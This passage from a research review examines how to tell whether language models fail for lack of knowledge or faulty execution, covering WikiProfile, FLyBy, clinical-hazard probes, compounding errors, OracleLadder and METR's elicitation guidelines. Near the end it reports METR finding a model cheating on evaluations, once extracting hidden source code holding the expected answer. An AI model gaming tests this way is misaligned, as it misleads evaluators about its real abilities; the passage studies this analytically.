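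Calderon and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a model that knows a fact should still know it when the wording or direction of the question changes. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing the wordings, across all models and question types, and found no significant differences. Direction had a much larger effect. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot say what B is, and had named this the reversal curse.

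The multiple-choice results suggest that the link is stored in both directions. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer, but when it only had to choose the answer from a list, it passed 91% of the reverse questions and 86% of the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. However, a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others. One of their sample questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and a model can rule out one of the four options, "Friends Again", without knowing anything about the band he formed.

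### Why the share of encoded facts may be too high

The figure of 95 to 98% applies to facts that Calderon and colleagues chose because models were likely to have stored them. They wanted even small models to have encoded enough facts to measure, so they used Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble pretraining data. They took the facts from the opening summaries of pages, and an automated filter used web searches to discard any question with more than one plausible answer. The remaining facts are well documented, and the figure would probably be much lower for a company's internal records or a local court's rulings.

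The storage questions may also reveal part of the answer. The text about Bobby Paterson's band gives its city, its founding year and three of its members before breaking off at "along with bassist". Calderon and colleagues rejected facts that seemed easy to guess, but these clues may be enough for a model that has only partly stored the fact. Asking storage questions about events that happened after a model's training would show how often it can answer from the text alone.

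The test may also miss stored facts. It uses only two passages of text, though other prompts might bring out the fact, and its majority rule ignores occasional successes. When Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded after a single correct response, encoding failures in the smallest Gemma model fell from 85% to 76%. An encoding failure is therefore good evidence of a knowledge gap only if the model also fails with other prompts and more samples.

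### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it already has. They acknowledge that deduction could produce a similar contrast, because a model that lacks one fact will often lack the related facts that might have let it deduce the missing one. They reply that each fact takes only one step, so the model does not need a long chain of deduction.

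Thinking may combine both processes. To answer the question about the Boardwalk club, a model could list bands from Manchester and check where each first played, using a stored fact in its easier direction to answer the harder question. This would explain why thinking helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions (19 percentage points) than on direct ones (12 points).

Thinking may recover fewer facts than the comparison suggests, because GPT-5 may do worse than it should with thinking turned off, a mode its training did not prioritise. In that mode it recalled 62% of the facts, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained to think in this way, recalled 66% directly. Thinking also made models miss a few facts they had recalled without it, so adding the facts recalled in either mode slightly overstates how well a model does with thinking on.

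### When nobody knows which fact is missing

WikiProfile's testers know which fact each question needs. But a failed physics problem may depend on several facts and many reasoning steps, and the tester may not know which one went wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore test points partway through a solution. They count a point as knowledge-like if all eight continuations from it fail, and as execution-like otherwise.

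The researchers cut off failed attempts by small models 20, 50, 80 or 90% of the way through, then compared the effects of relevant hints, unrelated hints and cues to reconsider. The relevant hints came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model that had solved each problem and then described a useful fact or strategy without giving the answer. These hints helped most at knowledge-like points, which were much more common in science problems than in mathematics, as one would expect if such points often involve missing facts.

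Larger models gained more from relevant hints than smaller ones did. A small model may therefore lack a fact, receive it in a hint and still fail because it cannot use it in its reasoning. So a hint that doesn't help is weak evidence that the model already had the information.

Eight continuations are too few to classify a point reliably. Lee and colleagues checked this by drawing 64 new continuations at each of 160 points in failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. At 76 points, the first eight all failed, which would classify the points as knowledge-like, but 28 of them produced a success by the 64th. More than a third of the knowledge-like labels were therefore wrong by the study's own criterion. The other 48 points could still have success rates of up to about 5%. At the 28 relabelled points, relevant hints still helped much more than cues to reconsider, so comparing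 hints with cues predicts the better repair even where the label is unreliable.

A bigger difficulty is that, for their main analysis, Lee and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved in 25 to 75% of 16 attempts. If the failed attempts used for the hints came from these problems, as the set-up suggests, the model could already solve all of them from scratch. A knowledge-like point would then often be a wrong turn from which the model rarely recovers, rather than a place where it lacks a fact. Starting again would be a simpler fix than a hint, and comparing restarts with hints would show how many of these points involve missing knowledge.

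A useful hint doesn't prove that a fact was missing either. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the wind force on an antenna using the area of the antenna's circular cross-section. It should use the area facing the wind, which is diameter times length. Two of eight continuations succeed before the model is given the correct formula, and all eight succeed afterwards. The two early successes make this an execution-like point, even though supplying a fact fixed it. In a medical example, the success rate rises from none in eight to seven in eight after the model is told that blood leaking around an artificial heart valve can destroy red blood cells. That looks more like a missing fact, but the model may have stored the fact and recalled it too rarely for any of the eight earlier attempts to succeed.

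### Teaching a model to ask for help

Lee and colleagues used the same distinction to train FLyBy, a small model that reasons by itself and can send short questions to stronger models. The stronger models never receive the original problem, and software rejects any question that copies too much of it. These restrictions are meant to stop FLyBy from handing over the whole task.

Training began with 95 rescued attempts. In each, Qwen3-4B had failed in all four unaided continuations but succeeded in at least three of four after receiving the answer to a question. Lee and colleagues combined these rescues with ordinary examples of reasoning to make 475 training examples. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with a smaller reward for those that took more resources to produce. They tested the trained model on 1,158 problems from mathematics, science, medicine and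 other fields, each of which Qwen3-4B had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cost of eight attempts (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B with more reasoning training | 4.5% | 21.6% | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B with one question at the start | 14.0% | 34.1% | 0.86 |
| FLyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% | 2.04 |
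| FLyBy-8B | 22.2% | 51.8% | 1.48 |

More training in reasoning without outside help made almost no difference, while access to a stronger model more than doubled pass@8. FLyBy-4B also did better than a version of Qwen3-4B that asked one question before starting, which suggests that working on a problem first helps a model find out what to ask. Lee and colleagues emphasise that FLyBy-4B surpassed the larger Qwen3-14B at about a third of the cost, which it did with eight attempts, though Qwen3-14B was still more accurate on a single attempt.

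Lee and colleagues also tested whether FLyBy-4B asks questions at the right moments. When it was about to ask a question, receiving the answer raised its success rate by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Making it continue thinking instead brought essentially no improvement.

It is harder to tell whether the stronger models supplied knowledge or reasoning. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B some of the stronger models' replies alongside the original problems, with thinking turned off. Accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2%, so the replies seldom revealed the answer. But a reply could complete the hardest step and leave the rest to Qwen3-4B, and a test with thinking turned off would probably not detect that.

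FLyBy-4B also reached a pass@8 of 28.7% on problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 16 times in a row. Qwen3-4B could probably have solved some of those problems with more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 3% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing the first 16 attempts and a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. Without new attempts by Qwen3-4B on the same problems, we cannot tell how much of the 28.7% is due to outside knowledge.

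Researchers have also had models answer their own questions while telling apart patents that have similar wording but cover different inventions. The models first classified the patents without help. They then wrote clarifying questions and tried again, once with their own answers and once with answers from outside. If a model's own answers fix an error, the model had the knowledge but hadn't used it. If only outside answers fix it, the knowledge was probably missing. Most errors were failures to use existing knowledge. However, the method can only find gaps that the model asks about. Writing questions and answers also gives the model more time to reason, which may fix some errors without helping it recall any particular fact.

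### What a model says and the probabilities it assigns

Testers can sometimes read the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of the answer it gives. These often show more than asking the model for a judgement, as in the grammar comparison described earlier. Suppose that after "Oasis played their first gig at", a model gives "the Boardwalk club" a probability of 20% and another Manchester venue 35%. The model is always wrong if the software picks the most likely answer, but right one time in five if the software samples. If the tester only checks whether the correct answer is more probable than "Wembley Stadium", the model passes. Comparing probabilities can reveal information that is missing from the model's answers, but the result depends heavily on which alternatives the tester chooses.

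Probabilities are also hard to use for open questions. "The Boardwalk", "Boardwalk club" and "the Boardwalk in Manchester" are all correct, and the probability is split among them, so measuring only one understates what the model has stored. Most companies don't provide the necessary probabilities for their models. For both reasons, Calderon and colleagues sampled responses instead.

The result also depends on when testers measure. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and notes to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard that required action. They then converted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into word probabilities and checked how highly words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked. Even when the model went on to flag the hazard correctly, these words ranked about 13,000th out of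 152,000 on average at the last layer. A reply seldom opens with "ambulance", so a measurement taken just before the first word can miss a warning that comes a sentence later.

### What a probe can and cannot show

As a model reads text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a label from a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the label.

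Basu and colleagues trained probes to separate 144 messages that doctors had labelled hazards from 256 they had labelled harmless. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless message, so guessing gives 50%. The model's written replies identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. Basu and colleagues subtract this sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and report the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

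Subtracting the sensitivity from the AUROC isn't valid, because the two figures measure different things. AUROC describes how well a classifier ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, while sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. A model that labelled every message a hazard would have a sensitivity of 100% even if it couldn't distinguish hazards from other messages. A probe with an AUROC of 98.2% could have a sensitivity of 45.1% if its cut-off were strict enough, and the subtraction would then give a 53-point gap even though both figures came from the same probe.

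Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly, and the model's replies were correct for about 70%, a gap of 26 points. The true gap is probably smaller, because the keyword search used to decide whether a reply had flagged a hazard missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues improved the search, the model's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%.

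The probe had another advantage because it learned the doctors' standard from hundreds of labelled cases, while the model received only a short prompt. The doctors counted privacy concerns and missed prescriptions as hazards, so a model might understand a message about one of these and still not recommend urgent action.

The dataset also made the probe's task easier. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether a doctor had written the text would reach an AUROC of about 83% without any medical knowledge. A probe on the model's first layer reached 96.4%, and later layers added less than two points. First-layer activations averaged over a message are still close to a record of its words, so the probe may have found differences in vocabulary that the model never used to assess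 danger. Training the same kind of classifier on the words alone would show how much the model contributes.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the activations. The model may have no way of using it in the reply, which testers can check by altering the activations and seeing whether the reply changes. Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases changed none of the model's decisions. In another test, they shifted the activations towards the average for hazards that the model had caught. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. They did not test a random shift at that strength, although at half the strength a random shift did more harm than good.

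These results suggest that the model's replies depend partly on the information that separates caught hazards from missed ones. They don't show that the model knew the hazards almost perfectly but failed to act on that knowledge. Calderon and colleagues avoided probes partly because researchers still disagree about whether such methods reveal what a model has stored. They suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only from a network's internals may appear in its ordinary answers, given the right context.

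### Choosing a repair

*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the WikiProfile study for Google Research, recommends larger models or broader training data for facts that a model has not stored. Developers can also pretrain the model further on the missing material. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply the facts through retrieval (searching documents and adding the results to the prompt) or other tools, which is usually better for facts that change often.

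Retrieval can also help with facts that a model has stored but cannot reach, so its success doesn't show whether the knowledge was missing. Retrieval also depends on finding the right text. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B to search Wikipedia, and its pass@8 on their hard problems was 25.8%, far below FLyBy-4B's 46.0%. The search returned about 2,000 characters at a time, while the stronger models gave FLyBy-4B short answers to specific questions. But those models also had information that Wikipedia does not contain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from asking precise questions and how much from having a better source.

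When a model has stored a fact but cannot reach it, Calderon and Yona recommend thinking, or post-training aimed at making better use of what the model has stored. The WikiProfile experiments give direct evidence that thinking helps, but they did not test post-training. Thinking on every question would waste compute, because only 10 to 20% of the facts in the strongest models need it, and there is still no reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

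If neither repair works, a probe may still be useful as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, as Basu and colleagues propose. The monitor could work even if the model never uses the information that the probe detects, but testing would first have to show that it can distinguish hazardous messages from harmless ones from the same source.

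## If a model can do every step, why does it fail the whole problem?

A model can fail a long task because small error rates compound. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). On longer tasks, it can fail almost every time even though it can do every step. But models also fail problems with only two or three steps after solving most of those steps separately, and compounding error explains these failures less well.

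### How fast errors compound

A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. Rearranging this gives the length of task that the model completes with a chosen probability s:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed without a mistake half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy gains too small to notice on short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer.

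The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. A rising error rate would make long tasks harder than the table shows, and self-correction would make them easier.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues built a task to test execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is 41 and "river" is −17, the model should answer 41 after the first word and 24 after the second. The model needs no stored facts or planning, because the prompt supplies the dictionary and each turn supplies the next word to look up.

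Sinha and colleagues ran this task on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. That turn needs no real addition because the total starts at zero, but the models also did much better at looking up numbers and adding them when tested on each skill separately. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although extra knowledge would not have helped with the task.

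Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the growing length of the prompt or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented answers were all correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

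Turning on thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. For models that don't think, deleting the earlier turns from the prompt helped, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words models could add in a single turn while being correct at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, per-word accuracy would be 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

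These counts describe models from 2025 or earlier and are not limits on current ones. Thinking models had already stopped showing the most discouraging result, the decline after earlier mistakes. A better model can still fail in the same way on a longer task, unless it makes no errors or catches the ones it makes. The task is also unusually simple. A model can add numbers in any order, but in many real tasks each step depends on the one before, and there may be several good plans.

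### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had taken a more pessimistic view of failures on long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they concluded that thinking models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle that become harder as pieces are added. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

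*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution to the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes some 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate a success rate reliably.

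Lawsen also found a mistake in the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents must cross in a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but models had scored zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

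However, the token limit does not explain the main result. Most models failed before they reached nine disks, and a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this in the corrected version and suggests that models cut their answers short even when they have tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues reply that, with eight disks, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255. If the models made wrong moves there, rather than just ending the list early, neither a token limit nor early stopping can explain the errors.

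A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results well either. A model that typically made its first mistake around move 40 would fail about half of its 31-move solutions for five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly. It also got through more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its error rate per move must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle.

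On the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence from both sides points to an execution gap. The programs show that models had the method, which is unsurprising for such a well-known puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the method in the prompt did not improve accuracy, as one would expect if the models already had it but could not reliably carry it out step by step. They saw the same pattern in a less familiar puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. Sinha and colleagues also interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures as execution failures, because the models follow the correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

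Length is an unlikely cause of the failures on River Crossing, because models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of the larger puzzles in training, which would make a missing skill a more plausible cause. Giving the models a method for this puzzle would help test that explanation.

### OracleLadder: adding help one level at a time

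Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, studied shorter problems, with an average of only about two intermediate steps before the final one. Their test, OracleLadder, works as follows:

1. A "teacher" model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a mathematics problem and its reference solution. It writes a roadmap of smaller questions, called milestones, whose answers a program can check. The final step, which turns the milestone answers into the answer to the whole problem, stays hidden because it would give that answer away.
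2. The model under test attempts each milestone separately, eight times. It passes the milestone test if it solves every milestone at least once.
3. The model then attempts the full problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and all the milestone answers. One correct attempt counts as solving the problem under that condition.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on 354 mathematics problems from the public NuminaMath collection. The models were Qwen3-8B-Base, two versions of it that they had trained with reinforcement learning, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each unsolved problem falls into one of five categories. The last column gives each category's lowest and highest shares among the six models.

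| Category | Solves every milestone alone? | Least help that solves the problem | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved directly | Yes or no | None | 15–45% |
| Roadmap gap | Yes | Roadmap | 7–12% |
| Milestone-execution gap | Yes | Roadmap and answers | 2–7% |
| Composition gap | Yes | No tested help is enough | 33–48% |
| Missing-milestone gap | No | Roadmap, with or without answers | 2–4% |
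| Capability gap | No | No tested help is enough | 6–16% |

The composition gap is the largest of the five gaps for every model. It covers problems where a model solves each milestone separately but never solves the full problem, even when it is given the roadmap and every milestone answer.

Output limits affected these results too. When Wang and colleagues allowed about 4,000 tokens per attempt, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 141 problems with or without help and ranked fifth of the six models. With about 16,000 tokens, the limit used for the table, it solved 183 and ranked second.

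A roadmap might help simply because it encourages a model to work in stages. Wang and colleagues therefore added three controls: a roadmap for a different problem, general advice on breaking a problem into parts, and the correct roadmap with wrong milestone answers. The results for one of the models trained with reinforcement learning were:

| Help given | Problems solved, of 354 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
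| Roadmap for another problem | 78 |
| General advice | 96 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong answers | 119 |
| Correct roadmap with correct answers | 140 |

Only help that matched the problem raised the score. All six models also scored higher with the correct roadmap than with the unrelated roadmap or the general advice, which is good evidence that they were missing a specific plan on some problems.

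### What the replications repeat

A matching roadmap also helped on other mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues took 38 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 that Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had failed four times in a row. In eight new attempts at each, it solved 2 with no help, 5 with a roadmap for another problem, 5 with general advice, and 17 with the correct roadmap. On 35 problems from another benchmark, MATH500, the correct roadmap raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 37.9%, while the rate was below 10% with either a roadmap for another problem or general advice.

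Another experiment in the same paper used ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The milestones were small helper functions, and the verifier ran the finished programs on test cases. Qwen3-8B passed on 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan and descriptions of the helper functions, and 88.8% with working versions of those functions.

The composition gap itself did not reappear, apart from one AIME problem. No MATH500 or programming problems fell into it. With working helper functions, Qwen3-8B solved all ten programming problems at least once. Wang and colleagues accepted a programming roadmap only after the teacher had produced a complete program that passed the tests, so these roadmaps, unlike those for the mathematics problems, could not omit a necessary step. But the teacher managed this for only 10 of 31 problems, which may have been the easier ones.

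The mathematics replications are weak evidence against a composition gap, because few problems could have qualified as one. Their roadmaps had about five milestones instead of two, and Qwen3-8B could solve only 29% of the MATH500 milestones and 38% of the AIME ones. It passed the whole milestone test on only one of the 73 problems. Nearly all the problems it couldn't solve even with help therefore counted as capability gaps.

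### What the composition gap contains

One problem gives clear evidence of a failure of composition. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but it still gave a wrong area in all eight attempts at the full problem, even when given both milestone answers. The roadmap contained enough information, since gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

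Most cases are less clear, partly because of grading errors. In one case, a model correctly gave both a maximum and the values that produce it, but the verifier read only the last answer and marked every attempt wrong. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems in the category, it attributed 22–29% of each model's cases to faulty grading or a faulty reference answer. Removing these reduces the composition gap from 33–48% of all problems to 24–37%. The corrected range is still rough, because GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of 20 problems that two of the researchers had independently attributed to faulty grading.

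Those two researchers examined 100 problems that one of the trained Qwen models never solved at any level of help. They judged that 50 had roadmaps with a necessary step missing, 26 had grading faults, and only 18 showed a genuine failure to combine the steps. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model again on these 18, it solved 11 at least once, including six with no help. In a separate retest with hand grading, the ordinary Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 when given all the milestone answers. Five of the 18 had defective reference answers.

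If 18% of the problems this model never solved were genuine composition failures, those failures would make up about a tenth of the 354 problems, while the category contains 47% for this model. The true share could be higher, because a fixed rule favoured explanations such as bad data when the two researchers disagreed, and because new roadmaps led to a solution for only 17 of the 45 problems whose original roadmaps were incomplete. Wang and colleagues put the upper bound at 74 of the 100 problems, but that figure includes every case they could not explain another way.

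The choice of problems also inflates the category. Wang and colleagues kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B-Base had failed it eight times but had solved each of its milestones at least once. This is close to the definition of a composition gap, so the 33–48% cannot show how common such gaps are in ordinary mathematics problems. The comparison between models still has some value. The category was also the largest for the three models unrelated to Qwen, although they too were tested on problems chosen because the milestones were easy compared with the whole.

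One success in eight attempts is a low standard for saying that a model can do a step. Errors compound across steps, so a model that solves each of two milestones once in eight attempts will solve both in the same attempt only about once in 64. Even if the final step were trivial, there would be an 88% chance that eight attempts at the full problem would all fail.

Supplying the milestone answers should remove that difficulty, but only if the model uses them. The stronger models solved almost as many problems when the supplied answers were wrong as when they were correct. Gpt-oss-20b solved 187 with wrong answers and 194 with correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 160 and 163. These models may have worked out the milestones themselves. If so, they could still have made the mistakes that the supplied answers were meant to prevent.

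Even a model that uses the milestone answers still has to complete the final step, which is not tested separately, so a model can pass every test without being able to do every step. In the area problem, for example, turning the two milestone answers into an area may require a method that neither milestone tests. If Qwen3-8B lacks that method, it has a knowledge gap, although OracleLadder would label it a composition gap. The success of gpt-oss-20b shows only that the help was sufficient for a model that has the method.

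The label can also depend on how many milestones the teacher divides the problem into. Wang and colleagues had a second teacher model write new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, with an average of seven milestones instead of two. Under the original roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b had a composition gap on 12 of these problems. Under the new ones, it failed at least one milestone on each of the 12, so 11 became capability gaps and one became a missing-milestone gap. Some of the new milestones may have been badly written or hard to grade, but others may have exposed a difficult step that the shorter roadmap had left for the end.

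Whether a problem could be solved with help was much more stable across the two teachers. In a larger group of 53 problems, their roadmaps led to the same result on 83% of problems without milestone answers and 87% with them. OracleLadder is therefore more reliable for showing how much a certain kind of help improves a model's results than for explaining why a model fails when no help works.

### Where planning, step and composition failures belong

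Sinha and colleagues' adding task shows an execution gap almost by design, since the model has the plan, the numbers and the ability to perform each operation. A milestone-execution gap is usually an execution gap too, because the model has solved the milestones at least once but can't produce their answers reliably enough while working on the whole problem.

A roadmap gap is harder to classify, because choosing the right steps is itself a skill. If a model can find the plan in 200 attempts but not in eight, it has an execution gap. If extra sampling, better prompts and light training all fail and only the roadmap helps, it probably lacks the planning skill, which is a knowledge gap. General advice didn't help, which is some evidence that the skill is missing, but the test used only one prompt with eight attempts per problem.

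A missing-milestone gap suggests that the model lacks a fact or skill, which the help then supplies much as an oracle fact would. Eight failures on a milestone are too few to establish this, so the testers would need more attempts before calling it a knowledge gap. A capability gap gives them even less evidence, since they have neither a step the model can do reliably nor any help that works.

The composition gap can fall under more than one of the three categories. A model that only sometimes combines the results correctly has an execution gap, while one that lacks the method for the final step has a knowledge gap. If the reference answer is wrong, the model may not have failed at all. Testers could first check the reference answer and the roadmap. They could then distinguish an execution gap from a knowledge gap by writing the final step as its own question, sampling many answers to it,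 and then training the model briefly on similar steps.

Exploration gaps could be present in any of the categories, because a single run of OracleLadder doesn't test what an earlier checkpoint could do. Wang and colleagues repeated the test during training. In one run, the number of problems solved with or without help fell from 152 before training to 114 after 30 steps of reinforcement learning, then rose to 165 by the end. At step 30, the model failed to solve at least 38 of the problems it had solved before training, within the attempts allowed. Some of that loss could be due to chance, and some to the training on worked solutions that came before reinforcement learning. But testers who saw only the checkpoint from step 30 could have mistaken a temporary loss for a missing ability.

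## How much of a failure can better prompting, tools or fine-tuning recover?

OracleLadder gives a model correct information about each problem. Testers can also try to improve results without giving the model information about the problem, by rewriting the instructions, adding tools, allowing longer answers or training it on a few examples. How much this recovers varies widely. In some experiments, training on a single example recovered most of a skill that the model had appeared to lack. Other failures remain after every attempted fix, and testers then have to judge whether the model lacks the ability or they have not found the right fix.

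### METR's three classes of failure

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed an early procedure for handling such failures. Evaluators split their tasks into a development set, which they may use to improve the model, and a test set, which gives the final score. They begin with basic elicitation, which includes some training in following instructions and using tools, room to reason before acting, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. They then sort the remaining failures into three classes.

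| Class | Definition | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on practically all tasks | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix, and the model may not learn the skill easily | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix works here but may cause failures elsewhere | Fix at least the most important ones | Leave what remains, or treat it as spurious |

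A failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses the task on ethical grounds. It is real if the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. When an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left, the failure is also spurious, because a reminder to check can fix it. When an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, the failure reflects a tradeoff, because telling the agent to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

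METR classifies failures by how easy a fix is and how widely it works, so failures from the same gap can fall into different classes. A model that doesn't know today's date lacks a fact, but METR calls the failure spurious because one line in every prompt would supply it. If the model lacks a fact that only one task needs, METR calls the failure real. Execution gaps also fall into different classes. Model B's repeated omission of the last subtraction in Pick's theorem would not count as spurious, since a reminder about that formula would help on very few tasks.

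METR lets evaluators count a run with a spurious failure as a success because it wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. This caution makes sense in a safety test, since somebody else may do the work later. But counting these runs as successes is risky when diagnosing a failure, because a model that refuses to start a task, for instance, hasn't shown that it could finish it. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task is much more informative.

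The guidelines include several checks on the evaluators' judgement. A third party can read the transcripts of failed runs and confirm that each failure is classified correctly. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and another team can later test that claim by trying. Very uneven scores by an agent on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are a warning that the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or the elicitation may be poor.

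METR described all of this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this procedure, or tested whether the three classes are natural groups or whether failures in each class respond to fixes as expected. Evaluators could test the classes by labeling each failure before trying any fix, then checking whether the fixes for "spurious" failures work on new tasks.

### How the treatment of cheating changed a result

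METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. One of the measure's main authors warned in January that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

A few months later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

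| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. For comparison, METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 75 to 350 minutes, less than a fivefold difference.

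Counting a cheating run as a failure gives a cautious lower estimate, since the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success measures the ability to pass by any means, rather than the ability to solve the task properly. Discarding the run left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

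A better repair would be to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

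### The software around the model

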